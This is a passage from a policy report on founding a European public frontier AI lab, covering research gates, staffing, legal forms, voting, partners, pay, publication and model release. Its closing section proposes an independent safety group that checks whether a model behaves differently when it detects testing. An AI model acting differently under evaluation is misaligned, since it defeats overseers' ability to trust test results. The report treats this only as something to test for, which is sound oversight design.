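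Small experiments can also hide a good idea. A method's removable error falls as computing power grows, at a rate set by the exponent b in the formula from earlier sections. Take a new method that has 20% more error than the standard one in a 4,608-hour experiment, but an exponent of 0.33 instead of 0.30. It draws level when

(C / 4,608)^0.03 = 1.2

which gives a C of about 2 million GPU-hours, the whole of a third-rung award. A gate that compares scores at one size would reject this method. The teams should therefore test every idea at three sizes or more and report how the gap changes as well as how large it is. This still won't catch every case. Over a sixteenfold range of sizes, the gap in this example would shrink from 20% to about 10%. The new method would still be behind, and random differences between runs can hide the trend unless the team repeats them.

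The lab can use the reserve to test whether the first gate works. Each year it could promote eight ideas that failed the gate, using 2 million hours, and compare them with the ideas that passed. If the rejected ideas do as well on the second rung, the gate is not picking out the better ideas, and the lab should run fewer, larger first experiments.

Another difficulty, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, is that promising projects prove themselves on different timescales. Quarterly gates help because a slow idea can wait for the next one. But a lab should limit each idea to two postponements, since a team can always argue that it needs three more months.

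### Moving people

Much of what a lab knows about a method is in its researchers' heads, including which settings failed and were never reported. When an idea enters the main path, at least one of its developers should move with it for a full development cycle, usually about a year, with a written right to return to exploratory work. The exploratory team should immediately get the money to hire a replacement. If it has to wait, team leaders will hide their best people or results.

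People should also move in the other direction. An idea that reaches the third rung needs engineers who can keep a run going on 1,000 processors, and most of them work on the main path. The main-path team could lend one or two to each third-rung project, starting just after the main pretraining run finishes. These engineers would also be the natural people to take on the idea later if it succeeds.

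The lab should limit how many people move from the exploratory teams to the main path. If more than about a quarter move in a year, or 15 out of 60, the lab is using its exploratory teams as a recruitment pool. If nobody has moved for two years, either the ideas are poor or the main-path teams are ignoring them, and the lab should be able to tell which from the gate records. New hires can help keep the exploratory teams different from the main path because, as March's simulation suggests, they know less on average but have not yet absorbed the official view.

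Moving between teams should not hurt a person's pay or chances of promotion. *USA Today* encouraged transfers between its units and considered willingness to share work when deciding promotions and pay. Similarly, a lab should credit the exploratory team for results that the main path uses, even if the team never publishes a model.

### Settling disputes

The lab director should be a different person from the technical head of the main path. Otherwise the technical head will settle every dispute between their own team and an exploratory team. The contact lens company Ciba Vision, the other main case in O'Reilly and Tushman's article, had a similar arrangement in the 1990s. The leaders of its breakthrough projects all reported to one executive who knew the existing business well and settled conflicts between old and new work.

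| Dispute | Who decides | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an idea goes into the next large run | The technical head | A comparison with the current method, and written reasons |
| Whether a result is real | Two engineers from neither team | A rerun from the shared code |
| Who gets scarce processors this month | The lab director, outside the protected share | The agreed schedule |
| Whether to reduce the protected share | The board | A published vote |
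| Whether to replace the main path | The lab director, with outside advice | A test close to full size |

Each side should be able to appeal once to the director, who answers within a week. The technical head must be free to refuse an idea, since forcing it into the model would recreate the problem of partners who own components. But if the technical head refuses two ideas in a row that have passed the third rung, the director should ask an outside researcher to review the reasons. The refusals may be right, because a method that works well alone can still work badly with the rest of the design.

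### Replacing the main path

Sometimes an exploratory team finds a method that would replace the main path instead of improving it. In O'Reilly and Tushman's sample, projects inside the ordinary departments did as well as separate units when the innovation was a direct substitute for an existing product. This suggests moving a likely replacement close to the main-path engineers once it has passed the third rung, although only a few of the 35 attempts can have been direct substitutes.

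The comparison must be fair to both methods. A new method may look worse than it is because engineers have spent years tuning the current one, or better than it is if its inventors compare it with an old or badly tuned version of the standard. The two teams should agree on the data, the computing budget and the tests beforehand, spend the same number of hours tuning each method, and have engineers from outside both teams do the final runs. They should also post-train both models, with a recipe adapted to each.

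A new method should save more computing time than the lab uses to switch to it. Suppose switching takes 10 million GPU-hours of extra experiments and the lab's final run normally uses 15 million. A method that needs 40% fewer hours for the same result saves 6 million per run, so the lab makes up the extra hours during its second run with the new method. If the method saves only 10%, this takes seven runs, and the lab should wait for something better or borrow the useful parts.

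The best time to decide is just after a large run, when the core team is free and users have a new model. For the next year, a few engineers can keep improving that model through post-training while the rest prepare the new path. The people who developed the method should help lead the new path, and most of the old team's infrastructure and data staff should stay, so the lab does not repeat Meta's mistake with LLaMA.

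The director should set a limit on this year of overlap before it begins. Teams that have spent years on the old method will find reasons for one more pretraining run, and 100 million GPU-hours a year isn't enough to prepare two large runs properly. If the new method fails at full size, the lab can return to the old one, provided it has kept the code working and retained the engineers who understand it.

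## Choosing the legal form, the owners and the board

To keep resources available to exploratory teams for several years, the lab needs commitments that remain in force after a director or minister leaves, and a legal body with secure funding to honor them. It also has to hire and buy within weeks, let one director settle research questions, and put people and processors where the work needs them, regardless of how much each country contributed. No standard legal form offers all of this. The forms that are hardest for a later government to abandon also take the longest to set up.

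### How the European Future AI Initiative would work

The European Commission proposed a frontier AI initiative in its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025. The Centre for Future Generations then described a joint project of France, Germany and the Commission, due to launch in the first quarter of 2026 as the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. The project launched in December with seven founding states. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

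The founders plan two legal bodies. The states will form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which EU countries use to run shared digital projects. Through it, they will pool their public computing time with any that the EU adds. According to Libnanews, the EDIC will be the shareholder of the lab, a non-profit European company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Each state must first complete its own approval procedure, and other states may join.

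A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) needs at least three member states. Under the 2022 EU decision that created the form, the Commission examines the application and establishes the body. The members then govern it through an assembly. The Commission has no vote there, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by centrally managed EU programmes.

With two bodies, governments can negotiate over computing time in the EDIC while the company operates as an ordinary employer. The drawback is a second level of supervision. If the company needs its shareholder's consent for a large contract, seven governments must first agree on how that shareholder will vote. The company's articles should list the few decisions that need this consent, such as closing or selling the lab, and leave the rest to the company.

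The founders should also clarify what they mean by a "European company". If they mean the Societas Europaea, the EU's own company form, the lab could later move its registered office to another member state without closing down. But companies of this type normally need founders from at least two member states, so the EDIC might have to start with a partner or take over an existing company. The form also does not make a company non-profit, so the articles would have to forbid dividends and name who receives the assets if the lab closes.

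Public ownership could bring the lab under the EU procurement rules described earlier, even though companies have promised most of the announced resources, because those rules cover bodies that the state controls as well as those it finances. The founders need to settle whether the rules apply before they make plans that depend on buying equipment within weeks.

Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium* attributes the private partners' entire pledge of €800 million over five years to AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Libnanews names them only as two of the founding partners. With just two sponsors, the lab could lose much of its support if one company changed its strategy.

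The advisory committee will help choose the director and the first research themes, and help write the rules for allocating public resources. Its members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network, Marylou Gabrié of the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Piotr Sankowski, director of the Polish research institute IDEAS. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee serve in a personal capacity.

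Much remains open, including several points that would decide whether the lab could train a large model at all.

| Undecided | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The director | The first research programmes, and which researchers will follow |
| The location | Employment law, pay, and how close staff are to the main computer |
| The licences for results and models | Whether outside universities and companies can reuse them, and what spin-off companies can sell |
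| The amount of cash | How many people the lab can employ |
| The machines, and each country's share of the hours | The size of the largest training run |
| Each private partner's contribution | How much the lab depends on one supplier |

A strong candidate for director will ask about the cash, the machines and the licences before accepting, so the founders should settle at least those three first. The research programme can wait until the director is appointed. The themes announced in Paris differ somewhat from earlier plans. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed AI agents, a field in which the leading companies invest heavily, among the early priorities. The Paris themes lean towards models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science.

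### A treaty organisation like CERN

CERN meets most of the requirements, but founding it took more than four years. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a European physics laboratory at a UNESCO conference in June 1950. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in February 1952 and chose Geneva as the site that October. Twelve signed the permanent convention in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954, after enough parliaments had ratified it. By then the provisional organisation had set up groups in several countries to design the first accelerators, so the laboratory already had plans and people.

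CERN's convention binds governments unusually firmly. Each member pays according to its national income, up to 25% of the basic budget, and no member could withdraw during the first seven years. CERN writes its own staff and purchasing rules. A Council of member states appoints the director-general for a fixed term, and neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government. The convention also excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available.

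Some of CERN's advantages came from working in particle physics. Companies were not building rival accelerators or offering physicists several times their salaries, and publishing the results did its members little commercial harm. A good accelerator also stays useful for decades, whereas AI processors lose much of their value within a few years. An AI lab that took four years to found would open several generations of models late.

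A treaty suits a project that governments expect to need for decades and can't leave to a few countries, such as the single, world-leading civilian project that Brundage proposes. A smaller lab can copy CERN's provisional stage and its ban on taking instructions from governments without a treaty.

### A Joint Undertaking

The Good Lobby, a non-profit, compared legal forms for the Centre for Future Generations, which had commissioned the work for its 2025 blueprint, and concluded that a Joint Undertaking would be a natural fit. This is an EU body set up under Article 187 of the EU treaty to run a research partnership. The Centre expected this form to combine public accountability with the flexibility of a start-up. A board of member countries would keep ultimate control. Two independent expert boards, one for the mission and one for scaling and deployment, would check the work against the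 institution's aims and publish their feedback.

Membership would start with the EU, the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later in additional tiers that would not give them sensitive technology. The money would come mainly from the EU, the member countries and large private partners, with some also coming from industry programmes, technology licences and renting out computing capacity.

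The history of EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, makes the start-up comparison hard to accept. The Commission proposed it in January 2018 and the Council of EU governments approved it quickly, that September. But it depended on the Commission's administration for two more years, and its staff work under EU civil service rules. A lab's founding regulation could include exceptions on pay and purchasing, but all 27 governments would have a say in the text, including those that don't want to fund the lab.

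This form makes most sense at the scale the Centre had in mind, €30–35 billion over three years, because that much money would have to come partly from the EU budget. For a lab of about €1 billion, an EDIC lets the interested countries go ahead without the others.

### A national agency with special freedoms

SPRIND began in 2019 as a company owned by the German federal government, which gave it more freedom only four years later. Its director, Rafael Laguna de la Vera, complained for years about the approvals it needed. A law that took effect at the end of 2023 made it easier for SPRIND to invest in companies, carry unspent money into later years and depart from federal pay limits.

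One government can pass a law creating a national lab faster than seven can ratify a treaty, and no other country has a say in where the money goes. But the lab then depends on that government's annual budget. Britain partly protected ARIA by barring ministers from dissolving it for ten years, but a government can still cut the funding of an agency it can't close. Other countries can join a national lab by buying research or computing time under contract, but few would pay much without getting a vote.

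### A centre run by a contractor

The United States has about 40 federally funded research and development centres. A government agency pays for each, and a university, non-profit organisation or company runs it. The California Institute of Technology has run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA since 1958. Staff work for the contractor, not the government, which makes hiring easier. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the agency must review the centre before renewing the agreement.

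Unlike the other forms, this one lets the government replace the managers and keep the laboratory. The University of California alone ran Los Alamos until 2006, when a consortium took over, and a second consortium replaced it in 2018. Most of the staff stayed. A European government could use the same arrangement by inviting universities or research institutes to compete to run its lab.

The best contractor may be a new non-profit that exists only to run the lab, although it would have no record for the government to judge. An AI company would learn from the lab's unpublished work, and American rules restrict operators from using such access to compete with other businesses. A university would bring its own pay scales and professors who expect a share of the lab's resources.

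### Block grants to independent institutions

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed X-Labs, independent research institutions that would receive large block grants for several years and decide how to spend them. The US National Science Foundation announced a related scheme called Tech Labs in December 2025, with awards of $10–50 million a year for each team.

A block grant needs no new law and gives the director the most freedom. Even the largest award would be only about half the €80 million a year in cash that the European lab might have, so it could pay for several exploratory teams but hardly for a large main path as well. The funder's only strong power is to refuse renewal, and by then it may have paid for years of poor work. A review halfway through, with a year's notice if the result is bad, would let the funder end the grant sooner.

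| Form | Security of money | Hiring and buying | National claims on spending | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDIC that owns a company | Depends on the contracts | Company pay, but procurement rules may apply | Moderate | Months, if approvals go well |
| Treaty organisation | Strongest | Its own rules | Strong | Years |
| Joint Undertaking | Tied to the EU's multi-year budget | EU rules unless the law exempts it | Moderate to strong | One to three years |
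| Freed national agency | Annual budgets, with some legal protection | Good after a special law | Weak | One to two years |
| Contractor-run centre | Renewable five-year agreements | Good | Weak with one government | About a year |
| Block grant | Fixed until renewal | Good | Weak | Months |

The times for the last three are estimates. An EDIC and a company are a reasonable choice given the initiative's budget and urgency, but its funding is less secure than CERN's. The founders can make it more secure with binding yearly payments from the companies and a written allocation of hours from each state. They should also decide on renewal in the third year, so that researchers who join in the fourth year are not working towards a closing date.

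### Counting votes

The Centre for Future Generations, in its assessment of the earlier Franco-German plan, advised the founders to move away from consensus. A simple calculation supports this advice. If each of seven states independently has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, all seven agree only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). With 15 states, that falls to 21%.

The voting rule affects which countries hold power. The founders have not published their contribution shares, so the table uses invented ones: 25% each for France and Germany, 15% for Italy, 13% for the Netherlands, 12% for Poland, 6% for Finland and 4% for Luxembourg.

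| Rule | Who can block a decision | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any state, including Luxembourg alone | 48% |
| Two-thirds of states | Any three, including the three smallest, which pay 22% | 97% |
| Two-thirds of contributions | Any group that pays more than a third | 94% |
| A majority of states that also pays more than half | Any four states, or any group that pays half, such as France and Germany | 98% |

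Real governments negotiate before they vote, so a board that requires unanimity would pass more than 48% of its proposals, but often after weakening them. The double majority looks best for ordinary business, because neither the two largest payers nor a group of small ones can force a decision on the rest. The founders could require the approval of two-thirds of the states to choose a site or admit new members.

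CERN gives each country one vote, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. It decides most questions by simple majority after trying to get close to unanimity. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation gave the EU half of the votes on general matters and required 75% of the votes when consensus failed, so the EU could block any such decision alone. A lab that expects most of its money from its member states should be wary of giving one member that power.

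### Pressure to spend where the money came from

Governments that pay for a shared project usually want some of the money to return. The European Space Agency measures this openly and tries to place contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to its contribution. The usual measure is

r = (share of spending a country receives) / (share of contributions it pays)

where a value of 1 means that a country gets back what it put in. A research lab with one main site can't come close to 1 for everyone. If it spends 70% of its budget in a host country that pays 25%, the host's figure is 2.8 and the average for the others is 0.4. To bring everyone to 1, the lab would have to scatter the core team whose members need to work together every day.

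In the 1960s, CERN's members nearly split their laboratory over where to build a much larger accelerator. Several countries offered sites for a second laboratory, and the dispute delayed the project for years. In 1970 the British engineer John Adams suggested building the machine next to the existing laboratory, where it could use equipment already there, and the Council approved the plan in 1971.

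A milder rule works for ordinary purchases. CERN can let bidders from countries that have received too little work match the lowest price if their own bid was within 20% of it, so it pays no more. A lab could use this rule for buildings and services but should exempt processors, because changing the type of chip can require months of software work.

The European lab will face this pressure first over computing time. If each state gives hours on its own machines, every state automatically gets its contribution back, but the lab gets scattered hours that can't support one large run. The EDIC could solve much of this by letting a country deliver its whole year's contribution at once. Suppose Germany owed a quarter of the 100 million GPU-hours. Lending 10,000 of its JUPITER supercomputer's processors for 90 days would supply 21.6 million of the 25 million hours, and the other countries could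 support small experiments for the rest of the year.

Each founding agreement should state what members receive instead of contracts, such as early access to models, places for visiting researchers, and responsibility for data in their own languages. The Centre for Future Generations also suggested mixed-nationality teams, which would make it harder for a country to identify a project as its own. If board papers start to include a table of spending by country, the director should ask which decision the table is meant to help the board make.

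### Partners who are also suppliers

According to the figures announced so far, private companies provide up to four-fifths of the resources for the lab's first phase. If votes were proportional to contributions, these companies could control the lab. The planned ownership avoids this by making the public EDIC the shareholder, but the companies can still influence the lab by threatening to stop paying or by supplying equipment that is hard to replace.

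Both named partners have business interests in European public computing. Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory* reports that LUMI-AI is AMD's second large European order, after a French supercomputer. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* reports that Schwarz Digits is competing for the EU's planned AI gigafactories. A lab that writes its software for AMD chips gives public buyers a reason to order more of them, and a gigafactory is easier to finance with a well-known lab as its tenant.

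The value of a gift in kind is also uncertain. Suppose a chipmaker donates processor time that has a list price of €100 million but costs it €50 million to provide. If its chips made up half of a €387.8 million order like LUMI-AI's, it would earn about €97 million at the same margin, before other costs. One extra order would repay the gift almost twice. The chipmaker might have won that order anyway, so this shows only that partners can have a good commercial reason to be generous.

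Excluding suppliers would be a mistake. AMD's engineers can help make large training runs work well on AMD processors, and the lab has no other announced source for most of its resources. The risk is manageable if the founders write some rules into the partnership agreements:

- An independent valuer prices every contribution in kind.
- Partners advise on technical questions but do not vote on purchases or on the choice of machines.
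- The lab runs its main training code on a second maker's chips at least once a year.
- Partners get unpublished results only on terms that outsiders could also obtain.

EU state aid law is another reason for the rule on unpublished results. If a company receives results from publicly funded research for less than the market price, the discount can count as public aid to that company. The lab's independent research normally falls outside that law, but paid work for companies does not, so the lab needs separate accounts for the two.

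The lab can tell from its ordinary records that it is becoming dependent on one partner if the test on a second manufacturer's chips keeps being delayed, or if only engineers on loan from the partner can restart a failed run.

### Scientists and officials on the board

Ministers and officials control the money and can defend the lab in parliament, but they seldom know whether a research plan makes sense. Scientists can judge the plan but may favour their own field. CERN combines the two by letting each member country send two delegates to its Council, usually one from the government and one who represents the country's scientists. A separate Scientific Policy Committee, whose members are chosen for their scientific standing, not their nationality, advises the Council.

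If seven states each appointed two delegates, the board would have 14 members, and every new state would add two more. The company's board can be smaller because the states already meet in the EDIC. Nine people would be enough: three officials, four researchers or engineers, and two people who have run large organisations. At least one of the researchers or engineers should have trained large models, since a board without that experience can't tell a normal failed training run from a serious mistake.

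Conflicts of interest are harder to handle on the advisory committee, because some members direct or work in institutes that may want to collaborate with the lab, and the committee will help write the rules for dividing public resources. Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave few people who know the subject. The committee can require members to leave the room when it discusses their institutes, publish who left and when, and appoint new members every few years. If committee members' institutes receive a growing share of the grants the lab awards to outside groups, the board should ask for an independent check of those awards.

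The Centre for Future Generations wanted a leader with both scientific credibility and political skill, and cited Matt Clifford's founding leadership of the UK AI Safety Institute as a partial model. Few people have both, so if the best research director dislikes politics, the board can appoint a second executive to deal with ministers, purchasing and law, as long as that person has no say over the research.

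### Which decisions belong to whom

The European arrangement has three levels, so the founders need to divide the decisions among the EDIC, the lab's board and the director.

| Decision | EDIC, as owner | Lab's board | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's purpose | Sets it, and changes it only by a large majority | Turns it into goals for several years | Proposes changes |
| Site and new member states | Decides | Advises | Advises |
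| Director's appointment and dismissal | Is informed | Decides by two-thirds, with published reasons | None |
| Total budget | Commits money and hours | Approves the yearly plan | Drafts the plan |
| Projects and staff | None | Reviews results afterwards | Decides |
| Large purchases | None | Checks conflicts of interest and sets a limit | Buys up to the limit |
| Licences | None | Sets one general policy | Applies it to each result |
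| Private partners | None | Approves agreements | Negotiates |

The technical head keeps the authority described earlier over the main model's design, and the director should have to give written reasons to override it. The board needs to set the director's purchasing limit high enough to cover a normal order for storage or a few months of rented processors. Otherwise a training run will stand idle while the director waits for the next quarterly board meeting.

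A fixed five-year term, renewable once, would let the director stay in office through a change of government in several member states. The board should be able to dismiss the director early for misconduct or a clear failure to pursue the agreed goals, but not for a disagreement over one project. Publishing the reasons for a dismissal would make it harder for the board to remove the director on a pretext.

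### Starting before the legal bodies are complete

The founders have four to seven months between the launch and the second quarter of 2027 to secure national approvals, a Commission decision on the EDIC, a registered company, a director and reserved computing time. CERN's experience suggests an interim step. A university or research institute in one founding country could employ the first ten or so people under a short agreement, with the states paying their salaries and a promise to transfer them to the company. They could build the shared code and write the technical requirements for the host machine while the lawyers finish.

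The agreement should name an acting director with real authority and an end date, perhaps 12 months after signature. It should also say that the interim host gains no claim to the permanent site. Without that clause, every country that wants to host the lab will try to delay the interim agreement too.

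## Recruiting researchers and deciding what they may publish

Whoever employs the first researchers, whether the interim host or the company itself, will ask many of them to take a large pay cut. Freedom to publish is one of the few things a public lab can offer in return, because the leading AI companies keep much of their best work secret. The founders should therefore settle pay and publication together. If the lab hires people on a promise of openness and restricts publication a year later, it takes away part of what they accepted in place of higher pay.

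### The pay gap

The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary are rare evidence of what a leading AI company pays in Europe. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £87.3 million on salaries and £168 million on share awards, or about £794,000 per person in salary and £2.3 million in total. These averages include sales staff as well as researchers, and a few very large awards may have raised them. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that stock awards across the whole of OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee.

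Anthropic's stock awards are also very large, with $26.8 billion in costs that the company has yet to record, according to its filing for a stock market listing (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*). It will record most of this over the next two years or so. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* put the workforce at 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so the unrecorded costs come to roughly $5 million per employee.

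Public bodies that recruit from these companies pay far less. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government. Its job advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, listed most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000. OpenAI's average British salary is about five and a half times the top of that range, before any shares. In late 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent post in fundamental research at £96,000 to £115,000.

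Despite the gap, the AI Security Institute employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Keeping people may be harder. The institute's *Careers* page includes praise from a chief scientist and a research director who no longer hold those posts.

### Ways to narrow it

The institute reaches its top salary by adding a technical allowance of £70,395 to a civil service salary of £74,605. Staff can spend the allowance as they like. The allowance raises pay without changing the government's pay scales, but the employer's pension contribution applies only to the base salary. A later government may also find an allowance easier to cut than a salary. The European lab will be a company, so it can set its own salaries unless the states attach public pay rules to their support.

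The lab still can't pay everyone at company rates. The €80 million a year it might receive in cash would pay about 160 people at the €500,000 assumed earlier, but only about 30 at the average cost of OpenAI's British staff. It could pay a few people much more than the rest. For example, paying ten people €1.5 million each would leave enough for 130 others at €500,000.

Those ten should have experience running large training runs. A recruiter quoted by 이 in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* estimated that only 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build and deploy a large general model. Much of what they know is never published. Meta reportedly offered the head of Apple's model team more than $200 million over several years, so the lab will not be able to outbid companies for the most famous of them. The lab should base the higher pay on a person's experience, whichever team they join.

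Timing may help a new lab recruit. Most of Anthropic's stock awards take four years to fully vest, which gives employees a strong reason to stay until then. Under the rules in its filing, eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the 2026 results. Some of them may then care more about the work than about the next award. This is only a guess, but a lab with a director and contracts ready in 2027 could test it cheaply.

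Fixed terms make a pay cut easier to accept, because a researcher can treat the job as a break from a company career. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, another advert for the AI Security Institute, asked for recruits who were available for at least 24 months. Two years suits exploratory teams with two or three years of funding. On the main path, a recruit would see only about two pretraining runs in that time, so the lab could offer those staff five years, the period for which its private partners have promised support. Short terms are much less attractive when the pay is low. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute was advertising a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465 that also required eligibility for the highest common level of security clearance.

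Joint university posts suit senior scientists who don't want to give up a professorship. The university pays part of the salary and the lab gets part of the scientist's time, which is enough to advise an exploratory team but not to run the main path. In November 2026, 59 European founders and scientists, including Yann LeCun and Bernhard Schölkopf, asked the EU to fund science-led institutes modelled on those of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (IO+, *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget*, 2026). Younger researchers are easier to attract. Tech.eu's *Choose Europe* (2026) reported that applications for the European Research Council's starting grants had risen by 60% and that applications for postdoctoral fellowships had doubled in two years. It cautioned that applications show interest but not whether researchers will stay.

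A non-profit has no shares of its own to give, but it can give staff shares in companies that grow out of its research. Suppose one exploratory team in ten founds a company worth €200 million, and its six members share 30% of it. Each would get €10 million. With a one-in-ten chance of being on that team, a new recruit could expect an average of €1 million after several years. OpenAI's British staff received about £1.5 million each in share awards in 2025 alone. The law may also make it harder to give staff shares. Tech.eu reports that start-up groups fear member states' changes to EU-INC, a proposed single company form for Europe, will restrict employee stock options.

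Spin-outs can also discourage openness, since researchers who hope to own a company have a reason to keep results from colleagues. The lab can reduce this secrecy by putting some of the shares in a pool for all staff and setting a deadline for publishing the underlying research.

Computing power per researcher is a stronger offer. If 60 exploratory researchers share 25 million GPU-hours a year, each has about 417,000, enough to run 48 GPUs all year. The British call for university labs offered two million hours to a whole lab. Company staff will be harder to impress. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending more than $2 million a year on research computing per employee, including employees who do no research. The European offer would be worth about $0.9 million to $1.9 million a year for each of 160 staff, so the gap in computing per head is much smaller than the gap in pay. But the offer will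 only appeal to researchers if they can start an experiment without a formal application.

### What freedom to publish is worth

In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers made to postdoctoral biologists who had each received several, and found that the more scientific jobs paid less. He compared offers to the same person because a strong candidate can often get both high pay and scientific freedom, which would make comparisons between people misleading. The result held for jobs outside universities.

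Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found large differences around this average. Respondents gave the lowest pay they would accept for industry jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. Abler scientists wanted more money to give it up, mainly because they cared more about publishing. A lab that restricts publication may therefore fill its posts cheaply but with weaker candidates.

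*The Price of Silence* also found that scientists who saw papers mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge. The first group may also leave sooner, once the papers have made them more employable. An interviewer can learn something about candidates' motives by asking which of their papers they are proudest of and why.

Researchers will accept lower pay for several things, including the chance to publish. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes a study of able people who chose riskier start-ups over better-paid jobs at large companies because they preferred the work. A public lab can likewise offer researchers unusual questions to work on.

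None of this closes the pay gap by itself. A researcher willing to give up a quarter of OpenAI's average British salary would still expect about £595,000, four times the AI Security Institute's top rate. The publishing studies also covered life scientists, who earned far less than today's AI researchers. Openness will mainly help recruit people who already have enough money, are early in their careers, or dislike secrecy.

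### Where openness has to stop

Some findings are dangerous to publish immediately. A method for finding software flaws, for example, helps attackers as well as defenders. Reid (2026) reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that governments and companies rushed in October 2026 to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find. When the lab finds a flaw in someone else's software, it can tell the owner first and publish after the flaw is fixed. For a general method of attack or a result in biology, a small panel should decide, and it should have to answer within two weeks so that delays don't discourage researchers from asking.

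The model itself can also be stolen. A thief who copies its weights, or parameters, gets everything the training run produced. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 800 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can copy in under two hours. If the lab limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the model to 10 megabits a second, the copy would take more than a week, and staff would have a fair chance of noticing. Such a limit is harder to impose on a public supercomputer with many outside users. If the lab intends to publish the weights anyway, theft matters mainly until the safety tests are finished.

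A commercial partner can reasonably ask for a delay of about 60 days before a paper is published so that it can apply for a patent, because in Europe an inventor who publishes first usually loses the right to one. The agreement should not let the partner change or block the paper. Researchers should see these terms before they accept a job, since the licences for the European initiative's results are still undecided.

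### Three ways to release a model

The Centre for Future Generations proposed three steps for releasing large models, based on earlier work by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The lab would start by publishing weights and restrict access more as its models became more dangerous. The proposal describes the triggers for these restrictions only in general terms, so the last column gives a suggested version that testers could apply.

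| Step | Who holds the weights | The Centre's trigger | A trigger that testers could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | The starting point | The model gives attackers little help beyond what existing open models give |
| Licensed weights | Approved firms, which pay towards the research | Open release would pose too grave a risk, for example in hacking or biology | The model gives clearly more help than any open model, and approved firms can keep it secure |
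| The lab's own service | Only the lab | Extreme security concerns | One stolen copy could cause severe harm |

Comparing each model with existing open ones keeps the lab from withholding models that add little danger. But if every developer does this, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, so the lab also needs some fixed limits.

In the later steps, licensed firms would fund the research, and the Centre expected that income from a service could exceed the cost of the programmes. The lab would then profit from judging its own models too dangerous to publish. The board, rather than the people who manage the income, should decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish, and it should make its reasons public.

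A service needs a product team and processors to answer users' requests, and the European budget doesn't cover these. A partner such as Schwarz Digits could run it, but the partner would then hold the weights. Keeping the weights private also doesn't prevent copying. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimated 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and says these probably included rival labs training models on Claude's answers. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion revenue over nine months.

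Weights can't be recalled once they are public. Within the first step, the lab can still give outside testers access to each model through a temporary service for a few weeks before publishing its weights.

### What the rules do to the teams

Strict security makes it harder to move people and ideas. In Britain, the two middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten, according to the AI Security Institute. Under similar rules, a researcher arriving from California could not join a secure project for two years. A developer with a new idea should spend a year on the main path, and a four-month check would use up a third of that year even for someone who meets the residence requirement.

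The lab can limit the damage by keeping few projects in the secure tier, as in the Centre's two-track plan, and by starting checks when it hires people who may later need clearance. It can also let most researchers run the experiments they need on the main model without giving them permission to copy it, since only a few engineers need to move its files. If researchers start repeating work because they aren't allowed to know about each other's results, the secure tier has become too large.

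Open publication has the opposite drawback, because richer companies may use the lab's methods before the lab does. A lab meant to secure independence can reduce this risk by delaying some publications. It could immediately publish ideas it doesn't plan to scale, and withhold the details of methods it does plan to scale until its own training run ends, for a year at most.

Longer secrecy would achieve little. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* described how Chinese labs learn each other's training recipes, including data mixes and model sizes, by hiring staff, and how candidates reveal technical details in job interviews. Each contract should state the longest publication delay the lab can impose. Main-path staff will usually wait longer to publish than exploratory staff, which is another reason to pay some main-path staff more.

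### Testing models before release

A safety testing group inside the lab should look for dangerous abilities, try to defeat the model's safeguards, and check whether the model behaves differently when it seems to detect that it is being tested. The group should not report to the technical head of the main path, who is responsible for the model's quality and release date. A bad test result threatens both, so a tester whose promotion depends on the technical head has a reason to describe a serious problem as a minor one.

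The group should report to the lab director but be able to go directly to the board, because the director also wants releases. Only the board should be able to dismiss the group's head. The group also needs its own processors, so that the main path cannot take them before a deadline. One percent of the European offer would give it a million GPU-hours a year.

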